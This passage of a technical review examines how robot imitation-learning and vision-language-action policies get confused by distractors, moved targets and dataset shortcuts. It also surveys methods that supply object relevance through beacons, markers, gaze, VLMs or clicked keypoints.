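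In simulation, PCD raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. On six real tasks, π0's success rose by an average of 108% in relative terms, and the runs took 24% longer. Some of these relative gains are small in absolute terms. Success at stacking cubes, for example, rose from 5% to 10%, which is one more success in 20 trials. PCD needs the target object to be specified, but it doesn't need a list of distractors.

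A robot can also remove the distractors physically. In *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model uses ten earlier runs to identify which objects disrupt the policy. The robot then moves those objects into a bin before starting the task. On three real tasks with up to five distractors, this raised the average success rate of π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, by 40 percentage points. Moving the objects avoids inpainting errors and clears obstacles that an edited image would only hide, but it adds about 200 seconds to each run.

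The model can misjudge which objects to remove. When Pangaonkar and colleagues asked it only to remove as few distractors as possible, it chose to remove the cup the robot needed in 12 of 25 simulated cases. Their full method compares sets of objects from earlier runs, but it can mistake objects that are always present for objects that matter. The collection bin was in all ten runs, and the model consistently classified it as relevant to the task.

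### Lookalikes and moved targets

Erasing distractors helps only if they cause the policy to fail. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests this on the 40 tasks of LIBERO, using three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Some tests add an object that resembles the target. In another, the target moves and a different object takes its usual place. The table shows success rates for three of the models, with 400 runs per model in each condition.

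| Change to the scene | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | LingBot-VA (world-action model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Distractor of the same category | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Distractor of the same colour | 92.8% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Distractor of the same shape | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Distractor with the same use | 93.3% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 4.3% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
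| Object blocking the usual path | 31.8% | 36.0% | 47.5% |

Even perfect removal of the lookalikes would help π0.5 little in these tests. If success in the four lookalike conditions returned to 97.2%, the average over all six changed conditions would rise from 70.9% to 74.5%. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from moving the target or blocking the robot's path, and erasing a blocking object from the image would leave it physically in the way.

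The moved-target failures also occurred on a real Franka arm. When another object took the target's place, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 10% in a pick-and-place task and from 100% to 0% in a box-moving task. The success rate of LaWAM, a world-action model, fell from 80% to 0% in both. Each figure comes from ten runs, but chance can't plausibly explain drops this large.

Lookalikes may do so little harm partly because these policies barely use the target's appearance. In another test, the researchers hid part or all of the target at different stages of the task, and π0.5's average success fell by only 3.8 points. Hiding the gripper was much more damaging. A policy that has learned where the target usually stands can reach the target without seeing it and won't be distracted by a second cup elsewhere on the table.

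This may help explain why lookalikes caused much more trouble for Song and colleagues. Their tests also used up to 18 distractors, and their policies may not have depended as much on fixed object positions as policies trained on LIBERO. The LIBERO results therefore don't show that lookalikes are harmless in general. Editing is probably most useful for a policy that looks for the target but confuses it with other objects.

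Earlier results on moved objects were similar. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models with over 90% success on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when objects changed position. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) points out that rewording an instruction or changing an object's appearance usually leaves the required movement unchanged, whereas swapping object positions requires a new one. A policy can therefore pass many robustness tests by repeating a familiar movement.

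### Why the arm returns to the old place

To find out what sends the arm to the wrong place, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the target with another object in five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved target in 42 of 200 runs.

They then left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the place that was correct for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Apparently, the scene determines where the first three models move, while the instruction determines which learned location the other three move to.

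After the target moved, the arm usually returned to the old position, even though π0.5's attention from the object's name to the image had followed the target to the new one. Attention there was 6.4 times the image average. To find out why the arm still went to the old position, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the action.

One route from the instruction to the action goes through the image features, which combine the object's name with its current position. Blocking this route reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0 in 200 runs, excluding ambiguous cases. The other route goes directly from the instruction to the action, and blocking it increased correct reaches from 29 to 64. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. This is strong evidence that π0.5 can use the target's current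 position, but that the learned location often overrides it.

Their remedy changes the policy's calculations at run time without retraining it. π0.5 generates a movement by gradually refining random noise, and v is the direction of each refinement. The corrected direction is

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the part that depends on reading the object's name through the image, and $v_d$ is the part that depends on the direct route. Zhang and colleagues estimate each part by blocking the corresponding connection and measuring how v changes. With b = 1, the formula removes the measured direct effect, while a strengthens the visual one. On LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with changed positions, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

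Erasing distractors would not break a policy's direct link between the instruction and the target's usual position. In the swapped scenes, a perfect edit could remove the object now in the target's old place, but the instruction would still bias the policy towards that place. *LIBERO-VPro* does not test such an edit, and removing that object might help in some runs. But policies that succeed with the target hidden evidently don't need to see an object before reaching for its usual position.

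### Shortcuts in the training data

Xing and colleagues trace such errors to how researchers assemble large robot datasets. They studied 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, a widely used set of over a million robot recordings. Most collections cover few scenes and tasks, and they overlap little. Only 165 of 182,158 task instructions appear in more than one collection. The camera position or background can therefore reveal which collection an image comes from, and so which task the robot probably has to perform.

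They measure this dependence with normalised mutual information, $\bar I(u,v)$, which is 0 when the relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large collections that share no values of either factor, and in which the factors are independent, Xing and colleagues prove that

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the total entropy, in bits, of both factors within the two collections. If each collection has one object position and one camera position, there is no variety and $\bar I=1$. If each has four equally common object positions and four equally common camera positions, the total is 8 bits and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3. Greater variety weakens the relationship but doesn't remove it, because the camera position still identifies the collection.

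A second result, that overlap between collections reduces the dependence further, doesn't hold in general. Suppose the cup is on the left in 90% of one collection and 10% of the other, and camera A records 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Both collections contain every cup and camera position, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero. But in the combined data the left position is correlated with camera A, and $\bar I$ is about 0.32. The proof also requires the shared values to be equally common in both collections, so including a few examples of each missing combination isn't enough.

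To test these ideas, they trained three policies on LIBERO data that linked camera position to the bowl's position, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Policies that had failed completely began to succeed when each data collection covered a wider range of camera positions or the collections' ranges were closer together. More object positions also helped the two VLAs, but not the diffusion policy, which had no language input. Giving each task its own camera position increased the number of camera positions from two to ten, but MiniVLA's success in the swapped scenes fell to zero because the camera position now identified the task.

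Erasing an object from these images could not remove the shortcut, because changing the camera position changes the whole image. More generally, removing a distractor cannot correct a policy that relies on the target's usual position or on the rest of the scene. BYOVLA can recolour a background, but this removes a misleading cue without making the policy base its actions on the target.

Editing the training images can provide that link and break the correlation while the policy is still learning. In their real-robot test with two cameras, Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera position, which raised success with the swapped pairings from 20% to 55%. In another experiment, exchanging objects between training scenes lowered a human-rated measure of shortcut behaviour from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

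*RageVLA* (2026) also relies on augmented training data, and its policy acts on a list of detected objects and their positions. On LIBERO's object tasks, it succeeded in 96.5% of runs in both the original and swapped layouts. When the researchers corrupted the list, success fell to 21.5% in the original layouts and 3% in the swapped ones. The policy had therefore learned to use the objects' current positions, which most of the VLAs in the swapped scenes failed to do.

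## Relevance supplied by people or by a vision-language model

A policy does not learn to follow the cup instead of the bowl from edited camera images or from more demonstrations on the same counter. But the person giving the demonstrations usually knows which object matters and can mark it, name it, look at it or click on it. A vision-language model (VLM) can also guess which object matters. Several methods train the policy on one of these signals along with the expert's actions.

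### A beacon on the plate

In RECON, the method of Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, a person attaches small radio beacons to the relevant objects before giving demonstrations. The beacons use the same technology as Apple's AirTags and report their positions even when the camera can't see them. The person removes them after the demonstrations, and the trained robot uses only its camera and joint sensors.

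RECON trains three networks together. The feature network f compresses the arm's joint state x and the camera image y into a short vector φ. The policy network π predicts the expert's action a from x and φ, while the beacon network h predicts the beacon's reading r from φ alone. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid x,\phi) + \log h(r \mid \phi)\big], \qquad \phi = f(x,y)$$

where the average runs over all the recorded moments. The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second falls as φ reveals more about where the marked object is, so training pushes the feature network to represent that object.

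Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues tested RECON on the task of carrying a piece of toast to a blue plate with a UR5 arm. The plate stood at the left or right edge of the table, and a red bowl, irrelevant to the task, could be anywhere. An expert gave two demonstrations for each of three arrangements. The researchers also recorded four seconds of "play data", in which someone moved the bowl while the beacon stayed on the plate and the robot did nothing.

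After four demonstrations, the plain behavior-cloning policy based its movements on both the plate and the bowl, and it failed when the bowl moved. RECON learned to follow the plate and ignore the bowl, especially with the play data. These results come from 20 test arrangements and three training runs.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

A simplified version of the toast task shows where the extra information comes from. Let p be the plate's position and q the bowl's, with −1 for the left edge of the table and +1 for the right. Suppose the bowl stood at the opposite edge from the plate in all four demonstrations, so that q = −p. One policy carries the toast to the plate, and another carries it to the edge opposite the bowl. Both reproduce every demonstration, and so does any blend that carries the toast to

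$$\phi_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,p - \lambda q$$

If the plate and the bowl are both at the right edge during a test, the policy with λ = 0 delivers the toast correctly, but the policy with λ = 1 takes it to the left edge.

The beacon readings from the demonstrations don't separate these policies. The reading r equals p, but p equals −q in every demonstration, so a feature computed from the bowl predicts the beacon perfectly. The play data do separate them. Suppose the plate spends half the time at each edge while someone moves the bowl evenly across the table. If the beacon network passes the feature through unchanged, its mean squared error is

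$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\phi_\lambda)^2\big] = \lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p+q)^2\big] = \tfrac{4}{3}\lambda^2$$

which is zero only for the policy that follows the plate. RECON therefore needs both the label on the plate and some recordings in which the bowl moves independently of it.

Even then, the loss doesn't strictly prevent the policy from using the bowl's position, because the beacon term makes the plate's position easy to read without removing the bowl's. In this example φ is a single number, but RECON gives φ more entries than the beacon reading so that it can hold other useful information. The spare entries could store the bowl's position.

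An extra demonstration with the bowl in a new place would also break the tie. The blended policy's error in that demonstration would be λ(p + q), so minimising the cloning loss alone would give λ = 0. In the real test, plain cloning gradually learned to ignore the bowl as the number of demonstrations grew.

The beacon mainly saved time. A demonstration took 16.6 seconds on average and attaching a beacon took 2.3. Four demonstrations with beacons and play data took about 75 seconds, whereas plain cloning needed more than six demonstrations, or about 100 seconds, to do as well.

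The type of beacon reading also matters. In a simulated task with four objects in a bin, RECON beat plain behavior cloning only when the beacon gave its position and the researchers added play data. Readings that gave only the distance to the object did not help.

### Markers, speech and masked images

CIVIL, which Dai and colleagues developed in the same laboratory, restricts what the features can contain. A person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, and the camera measures their positions. The person also says things like "look at the light on the coffee machine" during the demonstrations, and can use speech this way to identify an object that matters for its colour or state rather than its position.

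A segmentation model draws boxes around the objects that the person has marked or mentioned, and CIVIL blacks out the rest of each training image. CIVIL also paints out the markers, because the policy could otherwise learn to look for them, and they would be gone when the robot worked alone.

In the first phase of training, an encoder f turns each masked image y′ into two groups of features. One group learns to reproduce the marker's pose and has exactly as many numbers as the pose, which leaves no spare entries for the bowl. The other learns from the masked images through the cloning loss. In the second phase, a new encoder c learns to produce the same features from the full image y:

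$$L_{\text{causal}} = \sum \big\lVert f(x,y') - c(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

The robot can then act without markers, speech or a segmentation model.

However, the bowl is visible again in the second phase. If it always stands beside the cup, the new encoder can compute the cup's features from the bowl and still reach zero loss. Dai and colleagues add play data from new arrangements when they can, but this solves the problem only if the bowl moves relative to the cup. They do not compare CIVIL with and without play data, so the play data's contribution is unclear.

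The experiments with CIVIL on a Franka arm test directly for causal confusion, because they broke correlations that had held in every demonstration. In a cooking task, the robot had to scoop meat or stir vegetables. During training, a sauce bottle always accompanied the meat and a tomato can the vegetables. In the demonstrations for the other three tasks, there was always a yellow cup behind the button to press, a bowl in front of the cup to pick up, or an eggplant in the bowl to pull, respectively. With 20 demonstrations per task, or 10 for the button, CIVIL had the highest success rate in all four.

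One of the baselines also received segmented images of the relevant objects, yet it succeeded in less than 15% of runs on every task. It still used features of the whole image, so it could learn from the clutter, and it needed segmentation at run time, which often failed when the gripper touched an object. Specifying the relevant objects evidently helps little if the policy can still use the rest of the image or loses track of those objects.

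Ten people, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, then taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about nine when using markers and speech. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. With seven minutes of pooled recordings as training data, policies trained with CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of test runs, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

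Much of that difference came from the grasp, which plain cloning missed in 48% of test scenes and CIVIL in 15%. But the cup always started in the same place, so the policy did not need to distinguish it from other objects to find it. This part of the gain probably came more from greater precision than from a better choice of object.

### The demonstrator's gaze

People look at what they are working with, so an eye tracker can collect information about relevance without asking them to label anything. GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, turns recorded gaze into a map g for each image. Each gaze point becomes a blurred spot, and points from neighbouring frames add fainter, wider spots. Later frames count as well as earlier ones, because people often look at an object that is about to become important. The loss is

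$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\lVert A(o) - g\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss, $A(o)$ is a map of the activity in the encoder's last layer, and λ now sets the strength of the gaze term. A policy that responds strongly to something the player ignored pays a penalty. The trained policy needs no eye tracker.

In the 15 Atari games, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% (median 8.8%) on ordinary screens and 27.1% (median 21.5%) on screens that showed the previous action, a known nuisance variable. OREO's lead over plain cloning did not grow on the altered screens. GABRIL's larger gain there is better evidence that it reduces causal confusion, because general protection against overfitting would not obviously help more on those screens.

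GABRIL assumes that nuisance variables do not affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts can be distracted, and they discarded the recordings in which this happened. They collected 1,160 minutes of gameplay with an eye tracker mounted under the monitor, though in two games the method still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings had gaze data. GABRIL also improved the driving score by about eight points in a driving simulator, but they did not test it on a robot arm.

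Gaze may be less reliable when people control a robot. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, recorded 16 people as they moved a fork or spoon to a cup or knife rest. All 16 did the task with their own hands and normal vision. Eight also did it with a hand-held robot gripper, a control arm and a complete remote-controlled robot, and the other eight also did it while wearing a headset that showed a camera view. Some devices shifted people's gaze from the objects to the gripper, presumably because people had to monitor its movements. Policies trained on this gaze sometimes did worse than policies trained without gaze data.

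A model can also predict gaze, so demonstrations don't need an eye tracker. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the 32 image regions with the most predicted gaze overlapped those with the most recorded gaze by 68.6%, and by 82.3% for the top 64. But the recorded gaze came from people watching simulation videos, and the results of Ishida and colleagues suggest that it might have been different if they had been operating the robot.

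### A VLM that chooses the objects

AutoFocus-IL (Gong et al.) replaces the eye tracker with a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. The VLM first receives 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. An object detector finds these objects in every frame, and a matching algorithm tracks each one over time. Whenever an object enters or leaves the view, the VLM receives the current frame, the expert's action, the task description and the list of visible objects. It then selects the objects that matter for that action. The method removes the other objects' tracks until the set of visible objects changes again.

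The remaining tracks become a saliency map, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1:

$$\bar g_t(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \alpha^k \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-\mu^{(i)}_{t-k}\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2\beta^{-2k}}\right)$$

Here p is a pixel and $\mu^{(i)}_{t-k}$ is the centre of chosen object i, k frames ago. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.8, older positions produce fainter and wider spots. Dividing by the largest value gives $g_t$, and the policy trains with

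$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert (1-g_t)\odot \psi^2(o_t)\big\rVert_2$$

where ψ is the encoder's last feature map, enlarged to the size of the image. Activity on a chosen object costs little, while activity elsewhere costs more.

If the VLM chooses the cup and leaves out the bowl, a policy that responds to the bowl has a higher loss than an otherwise equal policy that responds to the cup, even though both predict every action correctly. Unlike RECON's beacon term, this penalty can favour the cup without recordings in which the bowl moves, because it applies directly to where the activity is in the image.

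The penalty is weaker when objects are close together. On the real robot, γ was 30 pixels and the images were 256 pixels wide. If the cup has not moved for five frames, a bowl centred 30 pixels away has a saliency of 0.73 and incurs 27% of the full penalty. At 60 pixels, it incurs 67%. Each cell of the feature map also covers a wide area of the image, so activity over the cup can still carry information about the bowl.

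Gong and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, on ordinary images and on images with icons showing the previous action. The table gives driving scores, which combine progress and safety.

| Test | Plain cloning | GABRIL | Best gaze-based method | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes, ordinary images | 47.8 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 62.4 |
| New routes, ordinary images | 12.2 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.2 |
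| Familiar routes, icons added | 32.8 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| New routes, icons added | 8.8 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL scored highest in every row without any gaze data. In the second and third rows, its lead over the best gaze-based method is smaller than its own standard error of three to four points, so the two approaches may be equally good there. Adding the icons did not widen its lead over plain cloning, which went from 14.5 to 12.0 points on familiar routes and from 18.0 to 17.9 on new ones.

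Much of the gain depended on spreading saliency over several frames. Without this, the average score over the four tests fell from 41.0 to 28.3, only about three points above plain cloning. The extra frames help compensate when the detector misses an object. Gong and colleagues did not test a version that highlights every detected object, so the value of the VLM's choices is uncertain.

AutoFocus-IL trained separate policies on a WidowX arm with and without distractors in the background, using 100 demonstrations for each. Without distractors, its method lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 runs and pulled a pot in 8, compared with 5 and 2 for plain cloning. With distractors, it succeeded in 7 and 6 runs, compared with 1 and 0. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the paper does not report breaking a correlation between the distractors and the actions. The result shows that the method can learn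 among clutter, but is weaker evidence that it would follow the cup once the bowl moved.

### Keypoints that a person can correct

A person can also correct the policy's attention after training. *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that predicts a few task-relevant points, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole. A person clicks on these points in the first frame of each demonstration, and a tracking model follows them through the remaining frames. With two points and 30 demonstrations, this takes about 60 clicks per task.

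The encoder produces a feature vector $f_i$ for each point and converts it into image coordinates $p_i = A f_i + b$. One loss term penalises the distance between $p_i$ and the labelled point. The features then go to a diffusion policy, along with the robot's joint readings. If a predicted point looks wrong when the robot starts, a person can click on the right place, $p_i^*$, and the policy receives

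$$z_i = A^{+}(p_i^* - b)$$

instead of $f_i$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of A. A second loss term keeps the two kinds of feature similar, and training switches between them at random so that the policy can use either. The tracker updates the corrected point for the rest of the run.

The table shows success in three simulated tasks: threading a cable between poles, placing a ring over a pole and scooping particles into a box. Each figure comes from 90 runs. The "coordinates only" version gives the policy the points' coordinates instead of their feature vectors.

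| Policy | Familiar | New positions | Patterned table | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 67.8% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| GuidedAttention, no correction | 83.3% | 55.6% | 45.6% | 34.4% |
| GuidedAttention, corrected | 84.4% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Coordinates only, no correction | 84.4% | 55.6% | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| Coordinates only, corrected | 87.8% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 63.3% |

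The labelled points helped in familiar scenes, but the patterned table could make the full version perform worse than the plain policy. The table affected the coordinates-only version less, perhaps because that version's input carried less information about it. On a real towel-folding task with colourful blocks on the table, correction raised success by roughly 80 percentage points over the uncorrected version and 40 over the plain policy.

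Success also depends on how the points enter the policy. In the ring task with both changes, the corrected policy succeeded in 83.3% of runs, compared with 3.3% for a policy that saw coloured dots painted on the image at the same places and 33.3% for one that saw boxes. On the patterned table, correcting only the pole, the more important point, gave 80.0% success, while correcting only the ring gave 30.0%.

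In the coffee-cup task, labelled points alone would not stop the network from relying on the bowl, because it could compute the cup's position from the bowl's and still match every label. But once a person corrects all the points at run time, the bowl can no longer influence the features that the policy receives. Murooka and colleagues did not test what happens when the correlation between the two positions is broken. The corrected policy also has help that the plain policy lacks, so the table measures the value of that help more than an improvement in what the robot learned by itself.

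### Whether someone must specify relevance

Dai and colleagues argue that people should communicate what matters, because demonstrations in which a correlation never varies do not determine the policy. But varied demonstrations, interventions and prior knowledge can also resolve this ambiguity, so a person does not necessarily have to name the relevant objects.

The toast experiment shows that more demonstrations can be enough. In Chen and colleagues' cube-transfer test, varying the extra cubes also fixed most of plain ACT's failure. Varying everything at random does not require anyone to know which objects matter, though someone still has to think of what to vary.

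Dai and colleagues also argue that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which would make this approach impractical in cluttered scenes. In their own linear model, however, the expected squared prediction error is about dσ²/N, where d is the number of independent features, N is the number of samples and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the demonstrated actions. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the data needed, so labelling can still save a lot of work, but the saving is not exponential.

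Interventions can show which objects the expert's action depends on with less data, if they move the right things. If someone slides the bowl and demonstrates the task again, the new demonstration shows that the bowl does not affect the expert's action. Altering only the image is less informative because it shows only what the network relies on, as BYOVLA's sensitivity test does. *ActGaze* (2026) describes a method that learns where to look from such image interventions instead of human gaze. In a LEGO assembly task, the method raised success in clutter from 13 to 15 out of 20, which could easily be chance, and made no difference under strong lighting.

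Learned gaze can also settle on incidental objects. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a robot that learned to direct its own gaze sometimes looked at a pencil pouch while putting a cap on a marker. The pouch had always been roughly straight ahead during data collection. It may have been a useful landmark, but it would mislead the robot if someone moved it.

Prior knowledge in a pretrained model can replace a person's labels. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction, asked which object types and colours mattered, and trained a policy on masks of only those objects. For "something that holds water", the relevant objects were a pan, a bowl and a container. In a sweeping task, the relevant objects also included the obstacle to avoid. GPT-4's choices were similar to those of human designers, took a fraction of the time designers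 needed, and made policies more robust to spurious correlations. The tasks were simulated and the object masks were perfect, so the experiment tested only the choice of objects, not the difficulty of finding them.

A robot policy built on a pretrained model does not necessarily use such knowledge. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that VLAs still performed well on LIBERO without the instruction, because the scene alone suggested the task. When the instruction asked for something different from the training task, the models followed it in 39.0% of cases. Removing the training task's object from the scene raised this to 64.4%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had evidently left strong visual shortcuts despite the models' pretraining. Explicitly asking a VLM which objects matter, and building the answer into the loss or the input, is therefore more promising than relying on a pretrained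 policy to identify them.

The VLM's answer still depends on information that people supplied earlier. Its training data contain many examples of people reaching for cups, and its prompt contains an instruction or frames from the demonstration. In the coffee-cup recordings, the gripper closes on the cup, and a VLM can infer that the cup is the target from what it learned about grasping in pretraining. The cloning loss alone does not provide that information. If a household has its own rule, such as leaving the cups alone when a red cloth is on the counter, the pretraining data are unlikely to include it, and someone would have to state it or demonstrate it with enough variation.

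A person need not label the relevant objects for every task, but without labels, the policy needs another source of information about which objects matter. Labeling makes most sense when demonstrations are slow to collect and the relevant objects are few and obvious. Varied demonstrations are safer when the teacher can easily rearrange the scene but might overlook something that affects their own actions.

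### Mistakes about what matters

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget a relevant object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could remind them. Neither their user study nor the RECON experiments measured how often people make these mistakes. If someone forgot to mention a coffee machine's light, CIVIL would hide it, as other masking methods would, whereas RECON leaves it in the image, where the policy can still learn to use it through the cloning loss.

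Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues simulated some labelling errors in a task where the robot had to move away from a red object that circled with other objects. With ten demonstrations, a beacon on a neighbouring object was worse than one on the red object but still better than none. Putting the beacon on a randomly chosen object before each demonstration was worse than using no beacon. Moderate noise in the readings did little harm, but high noise removed the benefit.

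Putting a beacon on the neighbour is a fairly mild mistake if the objects move together, because the neighbour's position then helps predict the red object's. Putting one on the bowl in the coffee-cup task would be more serious, because play data in which the bowl and the cup moved separately would train the features to follow the bowl.

VLMs introduce errors of their own. Gong and colleagues' VLM judges relevance only when the set of visible objects changes, so it could miss a pedestrian already in view who steps onto a crossing. Their object detector also failed to find the robot's gripper, so they had to fine-tune another detector for it.

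*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) covers a harder case, in which the robot must find a particular person's cup among similar ones. The system compares image features to choose the cup and highlights it for the policy. When it highlighted the wrong cup, the robot acted on that one. In 49.1% of failures on the real robot, the highlighting was correct in every relevant view; in the rest, it was wrong in at least one. In two simulated benchmarks, however, most failures came from the manipulation itself.

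Which objects should be labeled relevant can also depend on an object's state. Chavan and colleagues describe a task in which the condition of a medical instrument determines which of two containers it belongs in. Marking the instrument and one container as relevant before the demonstrations would be wrong whenever the instrument belonged in the other. The policy has to see both containers and learn when each one is relevant.
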